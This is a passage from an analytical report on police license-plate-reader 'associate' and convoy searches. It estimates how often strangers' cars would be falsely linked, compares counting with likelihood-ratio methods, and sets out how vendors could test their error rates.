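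A commuter's car that the cameras read 1,200 times a year would therefore be on about two lists by chance, which meets the proposal's minimum. A taxi that they read 20 times a day would be on about 12. A thief's car that had accompanied 12 stolen vehicles might not stand out from the taxi by number of lists alone.

The result is very different if detectives compare only two thefts they already have some reason to connect. Suppose the first list has 150 strangers on it and the cameras read each of their cars 1,200 times a year. Each stranger then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being on the second list, so the chance that at least one of them is on it is about 3%. A coincidence across three thefts would be rarer still.

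These figures are rough, because quieter roads at night would shorten the lists, while a stolen car that passed several cameras would lengthen them. Thefts on the same road at the same hour are also less independent than the calculation assumes, since the same night-shift workers might drive past each time. But the briefing note's claim that coincidence is unlikely is much more reliable for a few linked thefts than for a year's thefts compared all at once.

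The search dates also affect which vehicles appear as associates. The West Midlands search would have used only sightings from after each theft, when a thief was probably driving. If an officer searches the past 30 days for a stolen car's plate in OS Investigate, most of the sightings may come from before the theft, when the owner was driving to work. The top "associates" could then be the victim's spouse and neighbors. The press accounts do not say whether officers can exclude those earlier sightings from the associate search. Even if they can, the search may miss the thieves, who might not pass enough cameras together to reach the threshold of three.

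Police could also run the two kinds of search in sequence. At the 2021 meeting, a committee member asked whether the software could identify bandit cars and then analyze who else those cars were connected with outside the thefts. That might uncover the rest of a gang, but the first search would give police a reason to suspect only the bandit car, not a car that the second search found near it when no theft was taking place.

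### Has a convoy search solved a case?

It is hard to find a public case in which police credit a convoy search with identifying an accomplice. The successes that Flock and police publicize usually come from simpler searches. When Langley promoted Advanced Search in 2021, his example was a visual search. He said a Texas agency had uploaded a side view of a car, narrowed the results to one vehicle and made an arrest within minutes.

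Police1, a news site for police officers, describes an August 2024 case in Indiana that did involve an accomplice. After a fatal shooting during a drug deal, witnesses gave Fort Wayne detectives the suspect's plate number, and the detectives entered it into Flock's system and set up an alert. A camera detected the car as the suspect and an accomplice drove back toward Michigan, and police in Elkhart stopped it less than two hours after the shooting. Police needed only the plate number to find them both, because the accomplice was in the same car.

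Flock says in the "Measurable Results" section of its Enhanced LPR page that agencies can solve more cases with the same number of officers. The section contains no measurements and cites neither a case nor an independent evaluation to support this claim. Stanley complained in 2025 that the public knew nothing about how often Flock's algorithms were wrong.

Convoy searches may still be useful, since police may not want to reveal how they found an accomplice. The West Midlands briefing note raised the possibility that publicity would lead criminals to avoid the cameras. But Flock has sold the search since 2021 and advertises its other successes, so it would probably have publicized a striking case if it had one that police were willing to discuss.

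A few successes would not be enough to calculate the search's error rate. That would require counting how many cars the search listed and how many of them belonged to accomplices. The West Midlands partners reasonably proposed to start by comparing the software's results with thefts that police had already solved and cars they had already recovered. At the force's recovery rate of about 12%, a year of data would have included roughly 1,200 recovered cars.

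## How often would strangers' cars be paired by chance?

Neither Flock nor any outside group appears to have published an error rate for the associate search. A calculation can partly make up for this, because the reported rule (three co-occurrences within two minutes) is simple enough to apply to hypothetical traffic. If nobody in that traffic is traveling with the target, every associate is a false link. The number of false links ranges from about two to several hundred, depending mainly on whether the other drivers keep regular hours.

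### Cars that pass at random

Suppose the target drives to work and back on 22 days in a month and passes one camera each way, for a total of 44 sightings. Traffic flows at 600 cars an hour, so 40 other cars pass the camera within two minutes before or after the target each time. Suppose also that those 40 cars are drawn at random each time from 20,000 local drivers, and that the cameras read every plate correctly.

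Any one driver then has a 40 in 20,000 chance, or 0.002, of being near the target at each sighting. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k co-occurrences in n sightings:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is the chance at each sighting, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sightings out of n. With n = 44 and p = 0.002, the results are:

| Co-occurrences | Probability for one driver |
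|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9157 |
| 1 | 0.0807 |
| 2 | 0.0035 |
| 3 or more | 0.0001 |

One driver in 10,000 reaches the threshold, so about two of the 20,000 would qualify.

That is a low number, but it rises steeply with traffic. Since a stranger has to turn up three times, doubling the cars in each window multiplies the false links by nearly eight. McLeod, Cherrett and colleagues (2017), in *Using automatic number plate recognition data*, studied a road in Dorset, England, that carried 1,427 vehicles in one direction in its busiest hour, or about 95 every four minutes. With 95 cars in each window instead of 40, the same calculation gives about 25 strangers.

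The least realistic assumption is the fresh draw, under which a car near the target on Monday is no more likely than any other to be near it on Tuesday. McLeod and colleagues cite an earlier count on three main roads in Southampton, where around half the vehicles seen one morning came back the next, and 62% of those arrived within five minutes of their previous time. So roughly three in ten vehicles returned the next morning within five minutes of the same time, and a target with a regular routine would meet many of them again.

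### Commuters who share a half hour

A second calculation accounts for daily routines. Suppose 500 cars pass one camera every weekday morning between 7:45 and 8:15, each at a random time that changes daily. The target passes in the same half hour, but never in its first or last two minutes, and the search covers 22 mornings. None of the 500 drivers is connected to the target.

The window of two minutes either side covers four of the 30 minutes, so each car has a 4 in 30 chance, or 13.3%, of a co-occurrence on any morning. The same formula, with n = 22 and p = 0.133, gives a probability of 0.043 for no co-occurrences, 0.145 for one and 0.235 for two. These add up to 0.423, which leaves a probability of 0.577 for the three or more needed to qualify. About 290 of the 500 strangers would therefore qualify.

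Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Chance per morning | Chance of three or more | Strangers who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 58% | 290 |
| Target may also pass in the first or last two minutes | 12.9% | 55% | 275 |
| Window of two minutes in all | 6.7% | 18% | 90 |
| Search covers 5 mornings instead of 22 | 13.3% | 2% | 10 |
| Window of 10 seconds either side, the default in i2's software | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1 |

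The five-morning row roughly matches the seven-day retention period that Flock is adopting as its default. In this simple model, deleting sightings sooner would remove most of the false links, and a narrower window would remove even more.

An officer would see only 20 of the 290. About 10 of the 500 strangers would reach seven or more co-occurrences by chance, and another 21 would have exactly six, so if the tool ranks by count, strangers with six or more would fill the list. A real accomplice who drove with the target on three to five mornings would qualify but not appear. The officer couldn't tell from the list that anyone had been left out, because it would look the same whether 20 cars qualified or 290.

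The second calculation is a better guide than the first for most targets, because most car owners regularly drive to the same places at the same times. It may even underestimate chance pairings, because it assumes the two drivers' times are spread evenly over half an hour, and two punctual people can have the same usual time. If both normally pass at 8:00, each with a standard deviation of five minutes, they have a 22% chance of a co-occurrence each morning and a 90% chance of at least three in a month.

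### How regular is real traffic?

The assumption of 500 commuters who never miss a day is too strong for the Dorset road. McLeod and colleagues analyzed more than 55 million reads from 22 cameras between Dorchester and Weymouth over 210 weekdays. They called a vehicle regular if it passed the same camera on at least 30 of those days and the standard deviation of its passing times was no more than 10 minutes. By this definition, about a fifth of the traffic between 7 and 9 a.m. was regular. More than half of the plates seen at a typical camera in those hours appeared there only once in the whole period, though some of those were probably misreads.

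At the two busiest sites, between 36 and 102 regular vehicles passed in each direction every 15 minutes. The busiest half hour had 191. Nearly half of all regular vehicles appeared on fewer than 60 of the 210 mornings, so many were far from daily commuters.

These attendance figures can replace the 500 perfect commuters. If the target drives every morning and everything else stays the same, an average regular vehicle has roughly a 10% chance of three co-occurrences in 22 mornings. Across the 191 vehicles, that gives about 20 false links, enough to fill the list. The true figure may well be higher, because most of these vehicles were regular for only part of the ten months and presumably came more often during that time.

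So 290 is closer to a worst case than a typical result, but one camera recording one direction of travel on an ordinary road between two towns could still fill the list with strangers. The journey home would add fewer strangers. McLeod and colleagues counted 6,770 regular vehicles in the morning peak but only 820 in the afternoon, when people stop at shops or leave work at different times. Repeated co-occurrences in the evening are therefore somewhat better evidence of a real connection than the same number at 8 a.m.

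### Familiar strangers

Public transport offers a larger test of how often unconnected people meet again. *Understanding metropolitan patterns of daily encounters* (Sun, Axhausen and colleagues, 2013) used a week of fare-card records from Singapore's buses, covering more than 20 million trips by 2.9 million riders. An encounter meant two people being on the same bus at the same time. A rider encountered about 50 people per trip, and 18.7 million pairs met more than once over the five weekdays, an average of about 2.5 times.

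Most of those pairs were probably what psychologists call familiar strangers, people who see each other often and never speak. Some must have been couples, classmates or friends, but the roughly 1.6 million riders who had repeat encounters averaged 23 different people each in five days, and few people have that many companions on the bus. The pairs also tended to meet at the same time of day. When the researchers compared consecutive days, 85% of repeat encounters came between 23 and 25 hours after the previous one.

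The riders with the most repeat encounters per hour of travel were the most punctual. Their trip times typically varied by less than 15 minutes from day to day, compared with about 50 minutes for those with the fewest. If the same holds for drivers, a target who works fixed hours will collect more false associates than one who drives at odd times.

The Singapore data are also relevant to searches that go from associate to associate. Among the 783,247 riders with many repeat encounters, any two were just under three steps apart on average. Police who followed chains of encounters for three steps could get from one rider to most of the others.

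Counting looks better in a Melbourne study. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) examined about 18 months of released fare-card data, in which two of the researchers, Chris and Ben, had found their own cards. They searched for every card that touched on at the same stop within five seconds of theirs. Only 38 of Chris's 2,106 co-travelers appeared at least twice, as did 363 of Ben's 8,591. Ben was Chris's most frequent co-traveler, with seven occurrences, which they matched to meetings they had attended together. Chris ranked fourth on Ben's list, just below a child's card that probably belonged to a relative.

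Even a simple count therefore put real connections at the top. But the researchers used a window of 10 seconds in total, and Flock's is 24 times as wide if it covers two minutes either side. Even with the narrow window, Ben's list had hundreds of repeat co-travelers, and he could pick out the meaningful ones partly because he knew his own life. A detective looking at a suspect's list would not have that knowledge.

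Other records can help separate friends from familiar strangers. *Familiar Strangers* (2018) used phone records from Andorra and counted people as familiar strangers if they used the same cell tower within an hour of each other but didn't call or text each other directly. This test is imperfect because friends may use other apps, but plate sightings don't show whether drivers contact each other at all.

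### Which meaning of "confidence" would remove the commuters?

How many of the 290 commuters the 0.75 confidence threshold would remove depends almost entirely on what the score measures.

If the score measures confidence in the plate read, filtering by it would leave in nearly all the strangers' cars. The Dorset system gave every read a score of this kind, and the average was 90.1%. McLeod and colleagues applied a 90% minimum for one part of their work and lost about a quarter of their data, including, they thought, many genuine reads. They dropped the minimum when they looked for regular vehicles, because a plate that turns up 30 times is almost certainly real. The same reasoning applies more weakly to a plate that turns up three times beside the target, so a minimum read score would mostly remove plates that a minimum count would have removed anyway.

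If the score is the share of the target's sightings at which the other car also appears, virtually all of the commuters would be excluded. A car would need 17 co-occurrences in 22 mornings to stay in the results, and a typical stranger in the example has three. The chance of any of the 500 reaching 17 is less than one in a million. The punctual driver who shares the target's usual time would average only five. But a friend who drove in convoy with the target three days a week would have about 13, and would be excluded too.

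With five mornings of data, a car needs four co-occurrences out of five. On average, 0.7 of the 500 strangers would reach that threshold, so this version of the score would remove most commuters even with short retention. It would remove far fewer strangers if the target's few sightings all came from one trip.

A score that combined several kinds of evidence could fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how heavily it discounted busy roads.

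### Successive cameras, traffic lights and city gateways

Both calculations used one camera at a time. If the software counts every sighting and there are three cameras along the same road, a stranger needs to be near the target on only one morning to be paired. In the commuter example, the chance of this happening at least once in 22 mornings is 96%.

In Dorset, about a third of the vehicles that passed one northbound camera in the morning also passed another farther along. If a third of the 500 commuters likewise stayed with the target past all three cameras, and the others passed only the first, the number who qualify would rise from 290 to about 350. In a five-morning search, it would rise from 10 to about 90. Short retention therefore protects strangers far less on a road with several cameras, unless the software counts separate trips instead of sightings.

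Traffic lights increase chance pairings by collecting cars that arrived separately and releasing them as a group. Suppose a light near the camera turns green every 90 seconds, and the waiting cars all pass the camera within 30 seconds. With a window of two minutes either side, the number of strangers in the commuter example rises from 290 to about 330. With i2's 10-second window, it rises from one to about 11, because cars that would have passed a minute apart now pass seconds apart. The narrow window still gives far fewer false links, but a short gap between cars is weaker evidence that they are traveling together just after a light than on an open road. Lights also help strangers stay together from one camera to the next.

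The number and placement of cameras also matter. El Cerrito, California, contracts with Flock for 40 cameras, according to its police department's *El Cerrito Police Community Bulletin* (2026). With that coverage, most streets have no camera, and drivers heading to different places may pass the same cameras and no others.

Sensible camera placement can increase the overlap between strangers' sightings. In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) simulated Allentown, Pennsylvania, with about 125,000 residents and 74 plate-reading cameras. They placed 22 cameras at entrances to the city, 40 on busy interior roads and 12 near businesses such as malls and supermarkets. They chose the interior sites to catch as many different drivers as possible, a natural aim for a police department that wants to find a stolen car. But a camera on the main road into town records everyone who commutes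 from that side, and its records can't be used to distinguish people traveling together from strangers driving to work.

More cameras would record where the cars part, but the reported count adds one for each meeting and subtracts nothing when the target and the other car go different ways. Installing more cameras can therefore raise a stranger's count but never lower it.

### Misread plates

Police in Roseville, California, analyzed 1,427 Flock alerts and traced 71% of them to misread plates, according to records that Business Insider obtained and Carscoops (2026) summarized. That is hard to reconcile with Flock's claim that customers flag nine alerts in a million as inaccurate, though many officers may dismiss a bad alert without flagging it.

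Very few passing cars are on a hot list, so even a low error rate across thousands of ordinary cars can produce more false matches than real ones. The Roseville figure therefore does not mean that 71% of all reads are wrong. McLeod and colleagues cite reviews in which plate readers typically have a success rate of 85% to 95%.

Random misreads are unlikely to create false associates. If a camera reads a smudged 8 as a B, the resulting plate probably won't appear beside the target again. The larger problem is that misreads hide genuine links. Three co-occurrences require six correct reads, three for each car. If each read has a 90% chance of being correct, all six are correct only 53% of the time, so nearly half of the companions who drove past exactly three cameras with the target would fall below the threshold.

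Repeated misreads are more dangerous. If a camera misreads the same car the same way each morning, the wrong plate will be recorded as often as a regular commuter's, and it may belong to someone who has never used the road. In Semenov and Dorofeev's model, reads with one wrong character have confidence scores centered on 0.82, so a cutoff of 0.75 would keep most of them. Those values are modeling assumptions, not measurements of Flock's cameras. But repeated errors can happen on real roads, as they did when Flock's reader kept shortening the Range Rover's plate.

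### School runs, shifts and events

Some routines are much more tightly timed than a commute. Parents driving their children to school reach the same street within a few minutes of one another. If they arrive at random over 10 minutes and the target usually comes near the middle, each has a 40% chance of co-occurring with the target on any morning. Each parent would then have a 32% chance of at least three co-occurrences in a single school week and a better than 99% chance in a month. McLeod and colleagues cite one estimate that school runs, commutes and other obligatory trips make up around half of morning peak traffic.

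A tool that corrected for traffic could still overrate links between shift workers. Two nurses whose shifts start at 6 a.m. may pass the same camera at about the same time, on an almost empty road, three times in a week. Random coincidence is very unlikely with so little traffic, so the tool would rate the link as strong. But the link comes from their shared employer, and they may work on different floors and not know each other.

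Weekly events can produce the same pattern. People who attend the same religious service or home games leave the same parking lot at about the same time. Three weeks of this are enough to reach the threshold, and one evening may be enough if there are several cameras on the road out.

A shared car's camera record combines the routines of everyone who drives it. *Routine Pattern Discovery and Anomaly Detection in Individual Travel Behavior* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers commonly treat one plate as one driver, although several members of a household may use the car. If one parent drives the target car to a 6 a.m. hospital shift and the other drives it on the school run, strangers' cars from both trips can appear as false associates.

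### Testing the rule

All of these estimates depend on assumptions about traffic that would differ from road to road. Flock could instead measure how often strangers' cars are paired by chance by testing the search on the cars of volunteers or its own staff.

Outsiders could get a partial answer from a simulation. Semenov and Dorofeev have released the code for software that keeps a complete record of who went where, separate from the imperfect records an investigator would see. Somebody could apply Flock's reported rule to the simulated plate reads and check every link against the complete record. The simulated city includes commuters, delivery vehicles and repeat visitors from outside, so it should produce realistic false links. It has no carpooling, and a tester would have to add convoys.

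Their own tests give reason for caution about leaving the decision to a language model. They gave each of 16 models one task, which was to work out who had traveled together and who drove. The models could also consult phone, bank and vehicle records. Three scored above zero, though none above 0.5 out of 1. Six gave answers wrong enough to score below zero, and six declined to answer. One attempt per model is a small sample, and the task concerned people rather than convoys of cars. But the models that guessed had far more information than a list of shared sightings contains.

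## What methods separate travelling together from coincidence?

A count of shared sightings means little without an estimate of how many would occur by chance in ordinary traffic. In the commuter example, a stranger's car could co-occur with the commuter's an average of 2.9 times in 22 mornings, so three co-occurrences are not unusual. The better methods for finding convoys therefore compare how often two cars co-occur with how often they would if their drivers were unconnected.

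### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians usually express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | together) ÷ P(E | separate)

E is the evidence, the record of when and where cameras detected the two cars. The top line is the probability of getting that record if the drivers were traveling together, and the bottom line is its probability if they were traveling separately. A ratio above 1 favors traveling together, a ratio below 1 favors coincidence, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

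The commuter example can supply the numbers. Suppose a companion drives with the target on 30% of mornings and at a random time in the same half hour on the rest. The companion would then co-occur with the target on 39.3% of mornings, and a stranger on 13.3%. For k co-occurrences in 22 mornings, the ratio is:

LR = (0.393 ÷ 0.133)^k × (0.607 ÷ 0.867)^(22 − k)

| Co-occurrences in 22 mornings | Likelihood ratio |
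|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 39 |
| 10 | 690 |

Three co-occurrences would meet the minimum count reported for OS Investigate. But on this road, a stranger is about 34 times more likely than a companion to have only three, because a companion would normally have more. If the road were so quiet that a stranger had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a co-occurrence each morning, a companion would be about 31,000 times more likely than a stranger to have three.

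The answer also depends on the kind of companion the calculation assumes. An accomplice who joined the target only once in the month would be almost impossible to tell from a stranger on the busy road. The formula also multiplies the figures for each morning together, which is valid only if the mornings are independent. Sightings at three cameras on one trip are not independent, because a stranger near the target at the first camera will probably still be nearby at the second.

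Forensic scientists already use likelihood ratios for location data. *Establishing phone-pair co-usage by comparing mobility patterns* (Bosma and colleagues, 2021) calculates one for whether two phones had the same user and discusses its use in court. Galbraith, Smyth and Stern (2020) developed two ways to measure the strength of location evidence, using public tweets from Manhattan and Orange County, California. Linking two phones to one user is easier than finding companions, because someone who carries two phones takes both home at night, while two friends' cars separate after each trip.

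A likelihood ratio is easy to misread. *Forensic activity classification* (2026), on working out people's activities from digital traces, gives the example of traces that are fifty times more likely if the user was driving than if the user was sitting at home. The probability that the user was driving also depends on how likely driving was before anyone looked at the traces, so the ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the user was fifty times more likely to have been driving than sitting at home.

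### A test on simulated Montreal traffic

In *Detecting Convoys Using License Plate Recognition Data* (2016), Lawlor, Sider and colleagues built a likelihood ratio for plate readers and compared it with simple counting. They objected to fixed thresholds because tight ones miss companions who briefly take different streets, and because any two cars in dense traffic may stay close together for miles.

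Their method needs one model of cars traveling separately and another of cars traveling in a convoy. For separate cars, the software uses past traffic to estimate how likely a car is to go from each camera to each other camera, and how long the trip usually takes. On a highway with no exit before the next camera, nearly every car passes that camera, so seeing both cars there adds little evidence that they are together. The convoy model assumes that one car leads and the other tends to appear nearby within about 100 seconds. It allows the cars to swap places or use parallel roads.

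The software starts a test when cameras record two cars close together and updates the ratio after each new sighting of either one. With the settings used for the main results, it reports a convoy once the ratio reaches about 90 and dismisses the pair if the ratio falls below about 0.0001. Between those values, it waits for more sightings.

The researchers tried this on simulated traffic. They used 2008 travel data to simulate 2 million vehicles on the Montreal region's roads, and placed 75 virtual cameras along a few miles of Highway 40 and the roads beside it. They simulated two separate days, and the cameras observed about 500,000 vehicles on each. They trained the model on the first day's traffic and used the second day's as the background for the test. They then generated 1,000 two-car convoys and 1,000 pairs of cars traveling independently, with about nine sightings of each car.

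The likelihood ratio test detected 93.3% of the convoys and wrongly flagged 0.31% of the independent pairs. On average it needed five or six sightings of each car to decide.

For comparison, Lawlor and colleagues counted the sightings of each pair for as long as the two cars kept appearing near each other, and tried thresholds from 2 to 40. With a low threshold, counting found about as many convoys as the likelihood ratio but also flagged nearly 20% of the independent pairs. Raising the threshold reduced these false detections but missed more real convoys. At a very low rate of false detections, the likelihood ratio found many more convoys than counting did.

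The researchers also simulated convoys in which the second car took exactly the same route one second behind the first. Detection of these convoys fell quickly as the researchers required stronger evidence, and convoys whose cars sometimes took different roads were easier to detect. Two cars in the same lane look like ordinary traffic. The researchers attribute the easier detection to the fact that few cars use a service road beside a highway, so a car that does so while keeping pace with another on the highway is hard to explain as ordinary traffic.

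These results show that allowing for traffic can greatly improve on counting, but they don't show how well either method would work on real roads. The convoys in the main results were generated by the same model that the test used to recognize convoys, and the independent pairs by its model of separate traffic. Real drivers will fit both models less well. Even in these favorable conditions, the test fell well short of the 99.99% detection rate that the researchers had set its thresholds to achieve. Its false detection rate of 0.31% was better than the 1.1% target, but if that figure comes from a single set of 1,000 pairs, it represents about three mistakes, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

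The simulated cameras also read every plate correctly and never missed a car. They were so close together that one trip produced about nine sightings, far more than most trips would in a town with 40 cameras. Each test covered a single trip, so the experiment did not include the strangers who are hardest to rule out, such as commuters who drive the same road at the same time as the target day after day.

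Genetec and a Canadian public research council helped fund the work. Genetec sells plate readers and the "cohort" report described earlier, so it had an interest in finding a better method, but the paper gives enough detail for others to rebuild the test and check it.

### Why a good test can still give mostly false links

How much an error rate of 0.31% matters depends on the base rate, the share of compared cars that really are companions of the target. Suppose a search compares the target with 10,000 cars, five of them companions. The table applies the Montreal rates to that search. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured those rates on real traffic or for Flock's software.

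| | Likelihood ratio test | Counting with a low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False detection rate | 0.31% | 20% |
| Companions found | About 5 | About 5 |
| Strangers linked | 31 | About 2,000 |
| Share of links that are real | 13% | 0.2% |

The better test removes more than 98% of the false links, but the remaining strangers still outnumber companions by more than six to one because there were 9,995 strangers to begin with.

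The same result follows from a short formula:

odds after the test = likelihood ratio × odds before the test

The test flags 93.3% of companions and 0.31% of strangers, so it is about 300 times as likely to flag a companion as a stranger. But before the test, the odds that any given car was a companion's were 1 to 1,999. Multiplying those odds by 300 gives about 0.15 to 1, or a 13% chance that a flagged car is a companion's. For half of the flagged cars to be companions', the test would have to flag only about 0.05% of strangers, or one in 2,100.

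Narrowing the search helps as much as improving the test. If police had a good reason to consider only 500 cars, and the five companions were among them, the same test would link only one or two strangers, and about 75% of its links would be real. A search of the half hour after a robbery is therefore more reliable than a search of a whole month, if the robbers' cars passed enough cameras in that half hour.

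The base rate also matters for the confidence score in OS Investigate. If the score is meant as a probability, the same sightings should produce a lower score in a search across a large city than in a search of a few cars near a crime scene.

### Simpler corrections

A vendor could remove many coincidences without a full model of traffic. The easiest correction is to limit how many times a pair of cars can be counted together in one day. *The hierarchical organization of urban social overlap* (2026), a study of where people in cities cross paths, counts at most one encounter per day between two people at each location. For plate readers, a limit of one per day across all cameras would be safer, because two cars can pass several cameras on one trip. But this limit would not filter out commuters who pass a camera near the target every day.

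Discounting busy places deals with some of those commuters. *EBM* (Pham, Shahabi and Liu, 2013) describes two people who study in the same library every day but never meet, and points out that a raw count would give ten chance encounters in a crowded coffee shop ten times the weight of one meeting in a private office. Its method gives less weight to places that many people visit. A crude version for cars would divide each co-occurrence by the number of other cars in the time window. Three co-occurrences with 40 other cars in each window would then score 0.075, and a single one on an otherwise empty road would score 1.

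A pair can also earn a higher score for meeting in different places. Pham and colleagues measure this as diversity:

D = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of the pair's co-occurrences at each location, and the sum runs over all locations. Five meetings at five places give a diversity of 5, while any number of meetings at one place gives 1. In the small-town example, Car A, the friend's car, met the target once at each of three cameras and scores 3. Car B, the stranger's car, met the target three times on Elm Street and once at the bridge, and scores about 1.8. Diversity therefore ranks the friend first, whereas the raw count ranked the stranger first. But a stranger who happened to drive behind the target past the same three cameras would also score 3.

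The researchers tested their method on Gowalla, an app whose users checked in at places they visited, and compared its predictions with the friendships users had listed there. Using diversity alone, 96.5% of the friendships it predicted were real, but it missed many others. Discounting crowded places let it find 1.8 times as many. The method would probably do worse with cars, because Gowalla's users chose to check in at places such as restaurants, where friends often go together, while drivers pass a roadside camera because it is on their way.

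*Spatio-Temporal Linkage over Location Enhanced Services*, a 2018 paper on recognizing the same user on two different services, requires a minimum number of co-occurrences, some of them at different locations. It gives less weight to a record that matches many other people's records. It also treats two records as an "alibi" if they are too far apart for one person to have produced both. Companions can drive to different places, so an alibi would not rule out a link between two cars, but software could still lower a pair's score each time cameras recorded the cars far apart at the same moment.

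For cars, the most useful form of this requirement may be co-occurrence on clearly different routes, such as a weekday commute and a Saturday trip out of town, because few strangers share both. However, the search would miss an accomplice who joined the target for only one journey, such as a drive to steal a car.

Another correction uses the two cars' own routines. The software counts their co-occurrences on matching days, then counts again with the days mismatched, pairing the target's Monday with the other car's Tuesday, and so on. This is a kind of permutation test. If the cars co-occur as often on mismatched days, their drivers probably just keep the same hours. In the commuter example, a friend who drove with the target on eight of 22 mornings would have about 10 co-occurrences on matching days and only about three on mismatched ones.

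This check would remove most punctual commuters, but not two nurses whose shifts change together from day to day. It also needs many days of data. One car's five mornings can be matched with another's in only 120 ways, so an unconnected pair could still score highest on the true days up to once in 120 times. Among 500 unconnected commuters, that could leave about four false links. Flock's shorter retention period would weaken this check.

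### Companions who try not to look like a convoy

All of these corrections assume that companions behave differently from strangers, but criminals may try to look like strangers. *A Spatio-Temporally Associated Vehicle Discovery Method for Group-Crime Based on ANPR Data* (Zhao, Lin and Ding, 2024) describes three patterns in plate records from group crimes in a Chinese city: following closely, deliberately hanging far back, and taking a different route to the same place. Its method uses the gap between the cars at each camera, the number of cameras they share, how many of those are consecutive, and the distance and time the shared sightings cover. The thresholds are based on past cases.

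The paper reports an average effectiveness of 87.59%, better than two older methods, one of which found only cars that followed closely. But its summary gives no rate of false links. Loosening the rules to catch a driver who hangs back will also link more strangers.

The two older methods for finding companions in plate records gave different results for what appears to be the same case. One listed eight vehicles and the other seven, and only four were on both lists. The car that the first method ranked highest was missing from the second list, so an investigator's leading suspect could have depended on which method the software used.

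### What co-movement research measures

Computer scientists have developed much faster ways to find vehicles that move together, a task they call co-movement pattern mining. Their papers report high accuracy, but not at identifying which vehicles are travelling together on purpose.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Co-movement Pattern Mining from Videos*, define a pattern as a group of vehicles, of at least a minimum size, that pass a minimum number of cameras in the same order and within a set time of each other at each camera. They suggest a limit of one to four minutes to allow for traffic lights. Flock's reported two-minute window falls within that range, so it is not unusual for software of this kind. They also prove that finding every such group is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, and most of the paper is about speeding up the search.

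Bei, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Platoon Patterns from Traffic Videos*, allow vehicles in a group to miss a few cameras, because the older definition splits the group if, for example, a truck hides a car from one camera. Their algorithm ran up to 100 times faster than the method they compared it with. They tested accuracy on video of 337 vehicles over about five minutes in an American city, looking for two or more vehicles that passed at least three cameras within 60 seconds of each other. The new definition found 86% of the true patterns, compared with 62% for the old one, and 83% of the patterns it reported were correct.

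Those figures measure how closely the detected patterns match the ones perfect tracking would have produced, not the share of links that are real. Bei and colleagues created their list of true patterns by applying the definition to correct records of where each vehicle went, so a pattern could count as correct whether or not the drivers knew each other. In one of their examples, three vehicles move together through congested traffic, and the method succeeds by recognizing all three despite the blocked views.

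One of their speed tests used a month of trips by 2,756 taxis in Singapore. Without the steps that remove redundant results, the search produced more than two million combinations of taxis and routes that met the definition but were part of a larger group or a longer route. Passengers decide where taxis go, so very few of these groups can have been travelling together on purpose. The algorithm worked as intended, because the definition only requires vehicles to be in the same places at about the same times.

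An associate search needs this kind of work to handle missed plates and run quickly on billions of sightings. But an 83% score from such a study would not be evidence that 83% of the associates a vendor's search lists are friends, let alone accomplices.

### How a vendor could test its search

To measure false links, a vendor needs drivers whose relationships it already knows. Some would be companions who drive to the same places in separate cars and log each trip. They should follow each other closely on some trips, stay farther apart on others and sometimes take different roads, because a test with only closely spaced cars would exaggerate how many companions the search finds.

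The choice of strangers matters even more, because drivers picked at random from across a city would rarely pass the same camera at about the same time, and almost any method would look good. The vendor should recruit people who use the same road at the same hour, work the same shift or take children to the same school, and confirm that they don't know each other. It could then run the search on each volunteer's plate and count only the links to other volunteers, since it would not know whether links to anyone else were real.

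A small trial could not rule out a damaging error rate. If a test finds no false links among n independent pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below the one in 2,100 needed in the earlier example, the vendor would have to test about 6,400 pairs of strangers and find no false links. A group of 114 volunteers provides 6,441 pairs, but the trial would need somewhat more volunteers because each driver appears in many pairs, so the results are not fully independent.

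The vendor should choose its settings on one set of trips and test them on another, as Lawlor and colleagues did when they trained on one simulated day and tested on the next. It could then publish how many real companions the search found and how many strangers it linked for each time window, minimum count and search length, with separate figures for busy and quiet roads. Officers who see a confidence score also need to know how many of the links that scored around 0.8 were real, and how many strangers' cars the search had to choose from. Testers of a tool like OS Investigate should type requests as officers would and repeat each one several times, in case the language model returns a different list.

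## What does a repeated pairing of cars show about the people in them?

With a trial like that, a vendor could measure how often its search finds cars that really travel together. But an investigator who asks for a suspect's associates wants to know about people, which requires further inferences that plate readers cannot check.

### Four meanings of "associate"

Calling a car an "associate" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

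| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The cars were near each other | Clear images of both plates, on cars whose make and color match the registrations |
| They traveled together | More shared sightings than traffic and routine can explain, an unusual route in common, or a stop at the same place |
| The drivers know each other | Proof of who was driving, then calls, messages or witnesses |
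| Both took part in a crime | Evidence of the crime, and of what each driver did and knew |

Plate readers provide good evidence only for the first claim. Even there, OS Investigate's reported two-minute window is a loose definition of "near".

Even conclusive evidence that two cars traveled together doesn't show that their drivers have ever met, since a private detective can follow a stranger's car all day. People can also know each other well without traveling together. Two nurses on the same shift, for example, may be close friends who always drive separately.

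Inferring that an acquaintance took part in a crime is harder still. Suppose a burglar has one accomplice and 19 other friends and relatives, all of whom sometimes drive their own cars alongside the burglar's. A perfect search would list all 20 and no one else, but 19 of them would have had nothing to do with the burglaries. Ranking them by number of shared sightings might not help, since the burglar may well travel with a spouse more often than with the accomplice.

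### Can location records reveal friendships?

Location records contain information about who knows whom. In 2010 the computer scientist David Crandall and his colleagues published a study of 38 million photos, labeled with times and places, that about half a million people had posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The researchers divided the world into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, roughly 50 miles across, and looked for pairs of users who had taken photos in the same cell on the same day. They checked whether the users in each pair were contacts on the site.

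Knight reports in *Online photo coincidences betray your friends* that two randomly chosen users had a 0.0134% chance of being contacts. The chance was 5% for pairs with three photo coincidences and nearly 60% for pairs with five.

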